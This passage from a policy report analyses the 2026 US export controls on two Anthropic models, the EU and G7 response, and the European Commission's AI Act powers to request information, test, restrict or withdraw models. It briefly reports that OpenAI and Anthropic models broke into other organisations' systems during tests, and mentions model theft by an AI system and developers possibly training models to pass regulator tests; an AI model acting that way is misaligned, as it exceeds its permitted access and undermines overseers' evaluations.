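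Mayer Brown raises a different problem, which is that the EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item, and Lutnick did not say which item Anthropic's models were required for. Rozenshtein suggests that the model's outputs could be technology if they help someone develop or use controlled equipment or software for cyberattacks. This theory would also avoid the dispute about release, because the customer plainly receives the output. But the letter restricted the models themselves, including for harmless uses such as poetry and tax advice. To defend a total ban with this theory, the government would have to show that the safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

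The order's worldwide reach is also hard to reconcile with section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave BIS factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. A defender could say that a control on China alone would achieve little, because a foreign intelligence officer can easily open an account from somewhere else. That argument is much weaker for Anthropic's own staff, whose identity the company knows.

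The EAR contain a narrower tool that might have avoided some of these problems. Section 744.6 restricts certain activities by Americans even when they export nothing, and BIS said in 2009 that the section could apply to cloud services. BIS says the current version covers support for some military-intelligence users. It could apply to an American company that knowingly helped a Chinese intelligence unit through an online model, but it would not restrict service to an ordinary customer in Lyon. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a future control based on technical criteria that apply to every developer.

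Critics also object to the procedure. Section 4817 provides for an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology, and four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed this process. The government could answer that the provision allows interim controls and that a dangerous model might spread before a long consultation ended. That is a reasonable defence of an emergency order lasting a few weeks, but Lutnick's order had no end date.

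The broadest objection relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise executive decisions of great economic or political importance. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs, according to Rasser. The government could respond that Congress clearly gave it power over technology exports for national security, and that Lutnick applied this power to only two products of one company. This response is strongest for the model weights. If remote access counts as an export, BIS gains control over a large part of the online software industry, and it is harder to believe that Congress granted that much power without saying so.

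The order probably doesn't violate the Berman Amendment, which critics have cited against it. The amendment stops the government from restricting "informational materials" under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind US sanctions. A model's answers may well be informational materials, but Lutnick relied on the 2018 export-control act, which has no such limit.

The government had a plausible legal case for controlling who could handle the weights but a weak one for controlling who could send the models prompts. Rozenshtein thought the order had a "facially plausible legal framework", but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter's contents. He too doubted that remote use was an export.

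### Legion LegalTech and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, took these arguments to court on 23 June, when it sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). The company had built its product on Fable 5 and said that losing access was making its business less viable. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026).

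The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane on 31 July, confirms that the case ended after Legion's access returned. The lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether remote use of an AI model is an export. Anthropic was in a better position to seek one but had good reason not to. It got its models back through negotiation in less time than most lawsuits take, and it still has to deal with the same department whenever it releases a new model.

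Four members of Congress, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, also questioned the order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Liccardo's office, they put twelve questions to Lutnick on 18 June, including what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other available models had the same capability, what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions removed, and whether other developers would receive similar letters. They requested a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls.

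In testimony in July, Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that the government made its own assessments of frontier models. But his answers, as S&P Global reported them, did not include a standard that another developer could use to predict when it would receive a letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies.

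Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under the voluntary system. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order. He was presenting export controls as a reason to join a review that the order describes as voluntary. By September relations had improved. Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked," as Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported.

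## Europe's response and the G7's trusted-partner proposal, June and July 2026

The US order of 12 June did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. The European Commission objected within two days, and for the rest of June European leaders tried to persuade the US government to treat them as partners. In July the Commission turned to the developers with a plan for how they could give European organisations access to advanced models.

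### The Commission's first reaction

In a statement on 14 June, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns and called this a shared challenge. But he said that "contingency measures taken in this light should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He did not accuse the United States of breaking a trade agreement or any other rule.

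Regnier had accepted the security concern, so he could dispute only who the restriction should cover. In effect, the Commission wanted Washington to treat Europe differently from the countries whose intelligence services worried the United States.

The next day, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). She added that the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty, which is roughly the ability to use important technology without permission from a foreign government or company.

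The Commission had proposed a package of measures for this on 3 June, nine days before the order. It included a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to expand Europe's data centres. After the order, Virkkunen urged lawmakers to adopt such measures quickly.

### The trusted-partner idea at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen attended for the EU. At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed wider access to American models, mainly with Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Their idea was to let "trusted partners" use the advanced models despite the restrictions. Three diplomatic sources described the talks to Reuters, and one said the partners could be countries or companies (The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*).

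Whether trusted partners would be countries or companies mattered a great deal to the EU, because only three of its 27 members (France, Germany and Italy) belong to the G7. A scheme for G7 countries alone could have divided the single market, much as the AI Diffusion Rule had threatened to in 2025. A scheme for companies would have looked more like Project Glasswing, with American officials taking part in Anthropic's choice of members. The White House committed to neither and said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies.

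The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working lunch on 17 June. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that wider access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that could stop working at any moment. Clubic reported that Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, shared this worry and wanted democracies to have unrestricted access so they could protect their critical infrastructure. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said Europe needed to catch up on technology (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*).

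Von der Leyen was more conciliatory. She praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly, and said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said, as Japan Today reported.

Von der Leyen's argument was narrower than Macron's but probably better suited to its audience. Macron's warning about lost sales gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to lobby their government, but an administration that believes a model is dangerous may accept lost sales to control it. Von der Leyen appealed to the administration's own concern, security. If criminals break into a European bank, the damage can spread to American lenders, so the United States benefits when that bank finds its flaws first. This argument supports access for banks and other defenders, but it does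 little for an ordinary customer who wants Fable 5 to write software.

The executives also disagreed about who should lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to shape international AI rules and standards, according to a CNBC report based on two anonymous sources and relayed in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei asked the leaders to resist the temptation to fragment. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing and told the governments, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

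An American-led coalition would have suited Anthropic, which had just lost two products to an unexpected decision and wanted predictable rules. It appealed less to Europeans who objected to Washington deciding alone. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, said the main issue for countries outside the United States was control of their AI supply chain. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a Canadian developer, warned that dependence on a few large American companies weakened allied economies. Both men had a commercial reason to say this because they sell alternatives to those companies, but the events of the previous week supported their argument.

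### What the leaders agreed

The summit produced no agreement on access. The G7 (2026) addressed frontier models in a statement on economic growth, which asked finance ministers and central bank governors to work with financial supervisors on the subject. According to Japan Today, finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts would assess how the models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The assessment could help central banks understand the danger, but the statement did not oblige anyone to share a model.

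The G7 leaders had not settled the question of access to frontier models by the end of the summit. Macron said on the last day that he expected progress in the coming weeks. G7 Research Group (2026), a monitoring project at the University of Toronto, was therefore too generous on access when it judged that the substance of the summit's digital commitments more than made up for their small number. It rightly pointed out that AI chief executives had never before attended a working session with G7 leaders on access to frontier models and related threats.

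### The talks in Washington and the reported British request

Virkkunen described further contacts in a Bloomberg interview published on 25 June. "I have also addressed that myself with the Trump administration," she said, adding that the Commission had been speaking with Anthropic too. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) says the EU discussed the ban during a trip to Washington that week by "a top policymaker", while Omni's *Efter AI-stoppet*, a Swedish summary, says Virkkunen herself made the trip. Her words "also" and "myself" are at least as consistent with another official having made it.

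In either case, she confirmed that she had raised the subject but did not claim that Washington had offered anything. The next day, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. He used the diplomats' phrase from Evian but listed only American institutions. He lifted all the controls four days later, but there is no good evidence that European pressure was decisive.

Clubic also reported, without naming a source, that Washington had refused a bilateral exemption requested by Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister. Lutnick's list of American institutions is consistent with a refusal, but also with Britain never having made a formal request. Until someone involved confirms the refusal, it is weak evidence of how Washington would have answered the Commission.

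### Whether a scheme followed

No government appears to have adopted a general trusted-partner scheme by early December 2026. The end of the controls removed the urgency, and American officials kept deciding case by case. In mid-July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The framework the White House finished in August did not make clear whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

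An informal request from Washington could interrupt the work of even the British AI Security Institute, which had the best record of any foreign tester. The administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and reversed this only in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's report. A trusted-partner scheme would be worth more to Europe if it included fixed criteria and a notice period before Washington withdrew access. At the time of the summit, Clubic instead expected a status that Washington alone would define and could revoke.

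In October, Britain and Canada renewed a related partnership on AI security that covers common standards, coordinated evaluations, and exchanges of information and possibly staff (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*). The partnership may help both countries test models, but it cannot require an American company to provide them.

The closest American-led arrangement came in November, when the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in San Francisco on securing AI supply chains, such as energy, logistics and digital networks. No EU country was among the first to sign, though an American official told the Financial Times that he expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to do so the following week. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists working groups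 on innovation policy, adoption, supply chains and security, but no commitment on access to models. Signing would show that Washington counts the EU as a partner, but it would not give European banks any right to use Mythos.

### The Commission's Action Plan

Virkkunen presented the Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence to the European Parliament on 7 July and told reporters that no new legislation would accompany it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the plan therefore had no legal force and called a "European Blueprint" for access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities its most significant measure.

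In the plan, the European Commission complains that developers and foreign governments decide who gets these models, often without disclosing their criteria. It accepts that safety may justify a restriction. But an operator of a power grid that does not know how to qualify, or whom to ask, may lose months before it can start looking for flaws. The Commission and ENISA therefore promised to write guidance for developers by the end of 2026, containing:

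- criteria for choosing users, which would differ for public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers;
- security conditions, so that the new users do not create undue risks;
- a mechanism to speed up access, through which developers would also give early notice of planned programmes and users would share what they learn;
- contingency measures for cases in which a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws a model.

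Developers would not have to follow the blueprint. The Commission hopes to make it useful to them by linking it to the Code of Practice, which gives staged access as an example of how to reduce a model's risks. A developer that has to stage its release anyway could use the European criteria to choose some of its first users. This could also save work, since ENISA or a national authority is better placed than Anthropic to judge whether a regional hospital group in Portugal has secure accounts.

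The blueprint would have helped more in April than in June, because Anthropic was then choosing partners itself and a ready list of vetted European organisations might have persuaded it to include some. By June it had chosen European partners, but the American order cut them off. The Commission says the blueprint will serve as a basis for international cooperation, which is probably its best chance of influencing Washington. American officials might accept foreign users more readily if they trusted the European vetting, but so far they have not agreed to recognise it.

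The contingency measures respond directly to the events of June, but the Commission did not say what they would be. The EU cannot restore access to a model that runs on a server Anthropic controls, but it could make sure that organisations have already identified and tested other models that can do the same work. The Commission also raised the possibility of joint procurement, in which the EU and member states would buy access together. This might get better terms from a developer and help smaller countries that have little bargaining power, but it would not protect buyers from an export control.

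Two other measures would build up European expertise. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are to create a secure platform where organisations can try out AI on simulated infrastructure. Participants will pay their own costs and bring their own access keys, so the platform will not give Mythos access to organisations that lack it. The Commission also plans to fund a European centre for evaluating models, due in 2027, because most of the leading bodies that test models before release are outside the EU.

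That centre may struggle to attract developers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred the British institute because it has no regulatory power. The Commission stresses that the new centre will not certify whether models comply with the law. But the Code requires developers to pass external evaluators' reports to the AI Office, so a bad result could still reach the regulator. The same requirement covers British reports, so the centre's disadvantage is smaller than it appears, but a developer may still feel safer with testers the Commission does not fund.

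Bertuzzi concluded that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access. That fairly describes the blueprint's legal force. Guidance could still have mattered if it had arrived quickly, but the Commission had apparently not published the blueprint by early December. The industrial AI "blueprint" that von der Leyen received on 30 November is a separate document about using AI in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing.

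### Parliament questions Anthropic

A week after Virkkunen's presentation, Donny Greenberg, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, represented the company before the Parliament's internal market committee. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member, said the American restrictions showed that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had expected. Another Dutch member, Kim van Sparrentak, asked what Anthropic was doing to keep European users safe and to prevent its model from being "weaponized for geopolitical gain".

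Greenberg acknowledged that the technology brought "additional geopolitical complexity". He pointed to the Glasswing partners' work on finding flaws, and said that Anthropic would cooperate with the US government on a lasting framework to give customers and foreign governments more predictability. His answer was candid that the solution depended on Washington. Although Anthropic could promise to argue for its European customers, it could not guarantee their access if Lutnick sent another letter.

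Lucilla Sioli of the AI Office told the committee that the access blueprint would be important for relations with developers "in terms of the choice of the trusted users", according to IAPP. She wanted Europe to have a say in that choice. She also said the matter went beyond competition between companies and concerned technological sovereignty and security.

### Negotiating access or building European models

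Negotiation can give Europeans access to the most capable models soon, for the price of a subscription. The wait depends on the developer. According to The Next Web, ENISA waited about a week for GPT-6 Astra and five months for Mythos. The main weakness of negotiated access is that a developer or the US government can end it.

The harm from losing access would depend on what Europeans use the model for. A team that loses Mythos for eighteen days finds fewer flaws but keeps the repairs it has already made. An organisation that relies on a model to monitor its network every night would immediately lose part of its defence. Europe's exposure therefore grows as the models become more useful, even if its relations with Washington do not worsen.

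A European frontier model would remove Washington's power to switch off the service, but building one would take years. The Commission says the investment needed is hundreds of billions of euros, most of it from private investors. It argues that not building such models may cost even more, but gives no estimate. The Decoder reported that European experts agreed that the shutdown was a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do next. Europe's AI companies have fallen behind, and the continent lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them.

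The EU has begun some of this work. The Commission has given the EUROPA consortium time on public supercomputers to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages, and it is preparing a joint research effort with France and Germany. In late November it proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to invest in European technology, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*. The industrial strategy delivered that month aims to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 (IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026)). None of these efforts would have replaced Mythos in 2026, and a model that reaches today's frontier in 2030 may be far behind the leading models by then.

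Building the model in Europe would also leave other dependencies in place. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, told her colleagues that Europe's problem was mainly the infrastructure behind the models. The EU intends to keep buying American AI chips, and the United States has much more experience controlling exports of chips than of models. If Washington stopped new sales, Europe could keep using the chips it already had, which is better than losing a service overnight, but it would struggle to train the next model.

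The Action Plan also includes a cheaper, less noticed option, which is for organisations to use models that are already available, including open ones. The Commission aims to let them run such models on European public computers. This would provide a fallback within months, since nobody can withdraw weights that have been downloaded. An open model will usually miss some flaws that the best restricted model would find. This is tolerable while most attackers also have to use open models, but it is a serious handicap against an attacker who has stolen a restricted model or broken its safeguards.

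The case for negotiating is therefore strong for the next few years, provided that European organisations keep an open model ready as a substitute. Access to Mythos alone does not justify spending hundreds of billions of euros, because the money would arrive too late to help with the present wave of software flaws and other developers may soon offer similar capabilities. The spending makes more sense as insurance for an economy that expects to use frontier models in most of its industries, where a long interruption would do far more damage than the interruption in June did.

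## What the European Commission can demand of developers since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, so it could not use them in its spring dispute with Anthropic over Mythos. Before that date, it could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

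The Commission's powers are in Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* give the text as amended in July. Most of the procedure is in a separate law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office does most of this work for the Commission.

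| Step | When the Commission can take it | What the provider has to do | Fine for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Before any formal request | Explain its testing and safeguards | None specific to this step |
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | Supply documents and answers by the deadline | Yes, and for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |
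| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Give access to the model | Yes |
| Measures (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Yes |

The Commission does not have to take every step in order. It can test a model to investigate a systemic risk without first requesting information, and it can fine a provider for a breach it finds from the documents alone.

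### Dialogue, complaints and alerts

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes the AI Office's technical discussions with providers as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when these are not enough. The discussions had been going on since August 2025, so a cooperative company would have noticed little change at first.

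The AI Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" before each formal step. Before demanding access to a model, for example, the AI Office can ask how the provider tested it and which safeguards it uses. This takes both sides less work than an investigation. Talks alone did not get the Commission access to Mythos in the spring, but since August providers know that the AI Office can take formal steps if talks fail.

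A company that builds its product on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office under Article 89 that the model's provider has broken the rules, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. A hospital software firm, for example, might discover that its supplier's documentation is missing long before the AI Office does. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

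Article 90 gives a similar role to the scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members to support an alert. Once the panel has supplied everything the AI Office needs, the office has two weeks to decide whether to use its formal powers or close the alert.

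The panel therefore cannot force an investigation, but it can make the AI Office decide quickly, which is useful when a model is already on sale. However, getting 31 part-time experts to agree could easily take longer than the two weeks that follow.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

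The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf. A third of the panel's members (20 people) must agree, and they have to show that the panel could not do its task without the information. The AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

The consequences for a company that does not answer are less clear. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the amended AI Act distinguishes two kinds of request for certain AI systems, which are the products built on models. A company may ignore a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. A request by decision is binding. Article 91, which covers models, does not make this distinction, but the AI Office titled its first requests to model providers "Simple request for information".

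Published accounts disagree about when the Commission can fine a company that does not comply with a request. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, states that refusing a request is enough for a fine. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company does not respond, the Commission sends a new request and can fine the company only if it ignores that one too.

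The wording of the law supports Stan. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, even if the request is not a formal decision. A company that did not reply could counter that Article 91 requires the Commission to warn only about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, not about fines for failing to reply. The Commission will probably follow the route that Euractiv describes, because a fine is easier to defend in court if the company has ignored a binding decision, and because a decision gives the company something it can challenge there.

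### Access to the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It can then test the model if the information it obtained is not enough to establish whether the provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk across the EU.

The Commission demands access by decision, so the demand is clearly binding. The decision must specify the technical means, the parts of the model concerned and the deadline. It can also set a minimum connection speed. Speed matters because testers may need to run the same attack thousands of times, and a provider could obstruct them by answering slowly.

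The AI Act mentions access through a programming interface and to source code. In its implementing regulation, the European Commission added that its testers may get access to the weights and to the servers that host the model, and may inspect and change the system's internal state while they use it. They can have every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must also remove any technical constraint that would seriously impede the evaluation.

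If the AI Office wanted to test how well Mythos 5 can attack a power company's network, the public version would be useless, because its classifiers pass every question about hacking to an older model. Anthropic would probably have to supply a version without them. The public version would be the right one for testing the classifiers themselves. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 are a separate, voluntary arrangement.

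The Commission can require a provider to stop logging what the testers do, where this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, a developer could study the regulator's questions and train its model to do well on them. Anthropic would have to make an exception to its usual 30-day storage of traffic. Without logs, however, a provider would find it harder to notice that someone has stolen an account.

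CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, responded to the draft regulation in April by asking for stronger rights of defence and better protection of models' security. The security concern is reasonable for model weights, because the final regulation allows access to them without specifying whether they may leave the provider's servers. The Commission could avoid most of the security risk by having its testers work on the provider's machines, though the provider might then find it easier to watch the testers.

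The Commission can also hire outside experts to do the testing. A provider can object that an expert is not independent or not qualified, but the Commission may dismiss the expert over such an objection only if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves it.

### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure, but a provider that fails to carry one out can face a fine. The mildest is to correct a breach of Article 53 or 54, for example by writing the missing documentation. The Commission can also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation of the model has given it a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model.

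The Commission has to test a model before it can ask for better safeguards against a systemic risk, but Article 93 does not expressly require a test before the Commission asks for the whole model to be withdrawn. A court would be unlikely to accept a withdrawal based on thin evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The testing requirement also means that the AI Office could have strong documentary evidence of a dangerous weakness but no power to order the obvious repair until it had finished an evaluation, though it could fine the provider for breaching its duties in the meantime.

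The Commission can't switch off a model that runs on a server in the United States. It depends on the provider to block European customers or shut the model down, and it can pressure the provider with fines.

A provider may instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter, but it can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks them. Anthropic ended its dispute with the US Commerce Department in a somewhat similar way in June.

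Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and if the evidence shows an infringement at first sight. The regulation does not limit how long such an order can last.

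This is the closest EU equivalent to the American order of 12 June, but it may be open to legal challenge. The AI Act required the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission used a procedural regulation to create a new power. The Commission could answer that a power to withdraw models would be of little use in an emergency if the Commission always had to finish an investigation first.

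The Commission can now obtain regulator access by law, but European organisations still have to negotiate user and defender access themselves. The Commission's powers may also be of little use against a developer that never offers its model in the EU.

### The provider's rights

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that other companies have under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The authority must give the exact grounds for a measure. Unless the matter is too urgent, it must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts.

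Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence. The provider may ask for more time. In June, Lutnick gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with his order, though that order restricted a model and did not impose a fine.

After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. Normally, only lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company can see the full file, and they may not tell their client what the confidential parts contain. This protects competitors or customers that have given evidence, but it also means that the engineers who built the model, who are best placed to spot a mistake in the Commission's testing,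 may never see all the results. The outside advisers have a week to ask for a version of a document that they can show the company.

A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time spent in court.

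### How large a fine could be

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

For a provider with an annual turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum fine is the higher fixed amount of €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is 3%, or €600 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that level, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

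Basing the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies, such as the leading AI developers. If a company's sales have tripled since last year, the maximum is about 1% of its current annual sales.

The maximum fine is the same whether the provider broke one of its main duties, gave a misleading answer, refused access or ignored a measure, so a provider cannot count on a smaller fine for concealing a breach than for the breach itself. The Commission sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must take account of commitments made under the Code of Practice.

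The July amendments also let the AI Office impose periodic penalty payments, which build up for as long as a company fails to comply, but Legal 500 describes this power only for certain AI systems. Article 101 mentions such payments when it explains how to calculate a penalty, yet the power it grants the Commission over model providers is to impose fines. If periodic payments don't apply to model providers, a very rich company could treat a refusal as a single large expense, though it would risk another fine if it refused again.

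The Commission has shown that it will fine American technology companies. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### The first requests, 24 August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported on the requests on 26 August.

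On 1 September Regnier told reporters that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. He would not name them. He explained that these were simple requests and that the Commission was still talking to all the companies, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

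Virkkunen said about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq both put the copyright group alone at more than 30, but Virkkunen's figures fit Regnier's total better. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, so some companies may have received both sets, which could partly explain the differing counts.

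The AI Office asked how companies protect their models against theft, whether by people or by an AI system. Its questions covered both computer security and the physical protection of buildings and equipment. It also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission asked the companies about their practices and also sent them guidance on how the AI Office expects an outside evaluation to work.

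The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had found earlier that many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none at all.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received the safety request, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic received it even though they had also been talking to the Commission for months. Both companies had admitted in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, which gave the AI Office a reason to want their answers in writing.

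Little is known about what the Commission did with the replies. By early December it had apparently not published them or disclosed which companies had answered in full. In October Virkkunen described the questions but gave no findings. The inquiries the Commission pursued in public that autumn concerned the break-ins, and it is unclear how much the August replies contributed to them.

The secrecy is well justified for security, because a detailed account of how OpenAI protects its weights would help someone trying to steal them. It is harder to justify for the copyright replies, because the law already requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission could at least have named the companies that still had not published one.

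### Whether the AI Office can test the models

The Commission can make little use of its right to inspect models without people who know how to test them. The AI Office has more than 125 staff, but they also do policy and legal work, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff alone.

The Commission has tried to narrow the gap. It advertised contract positions in two of the AI Office's units and planned to add 40 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as the office's Lead Scientific Adviser. His brief covers innovation and AI adoption as well as model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. He can help the AI Office choose good tests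 and recognise poor ones, but he can't do the work of a team of engineers.

Outside contractors could do more of the evaluation work. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, choose from a standing list of experts, or buy evaluations through its normal procurement procedure. The panel's members are academics and practitioners who serve two-year terms, and the AI Office cannot assume they will be free for weeks of testing at short notice.

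The independence requirements may also exclude some of the best candidates. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert had with providers in at least the previous 12 months. Much of the experience in testing frontier models belongs to people whom developers have hired. The Commission has good reason to be wary of evaluators who hope for more work from OpenAI, but applying the rule strictly may leave it with less experienced ones.

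The AI Office also needs somewhere to run its tests. Etailment reported that in September the Commission was still building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on the companies' own statements, and was discussing this with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission would not say which versions of their models it would test. The European evaluation centre promised in July is not due until 2027.

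Virkkunen said in October that evaluating the models keeps getting harder because they are now so advanced, and that it takes a great deal of talent, expertise and time.

The AI Office can probably repeat a company's published tests and notice if the results differ. It is less likely to discover a capability that the developer has missed. To do that in cybersecurity, it would need to build realistic networks for a model to attack, as the British institute did for its 32-step test, and have people who can tell a real break-in from a lucky guess. With good contractors, the AI Office might manage this for one or two models at a time, but not for all of the roughly ten companies that received its safety questions.

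### How far the powers depend on what providers disclose

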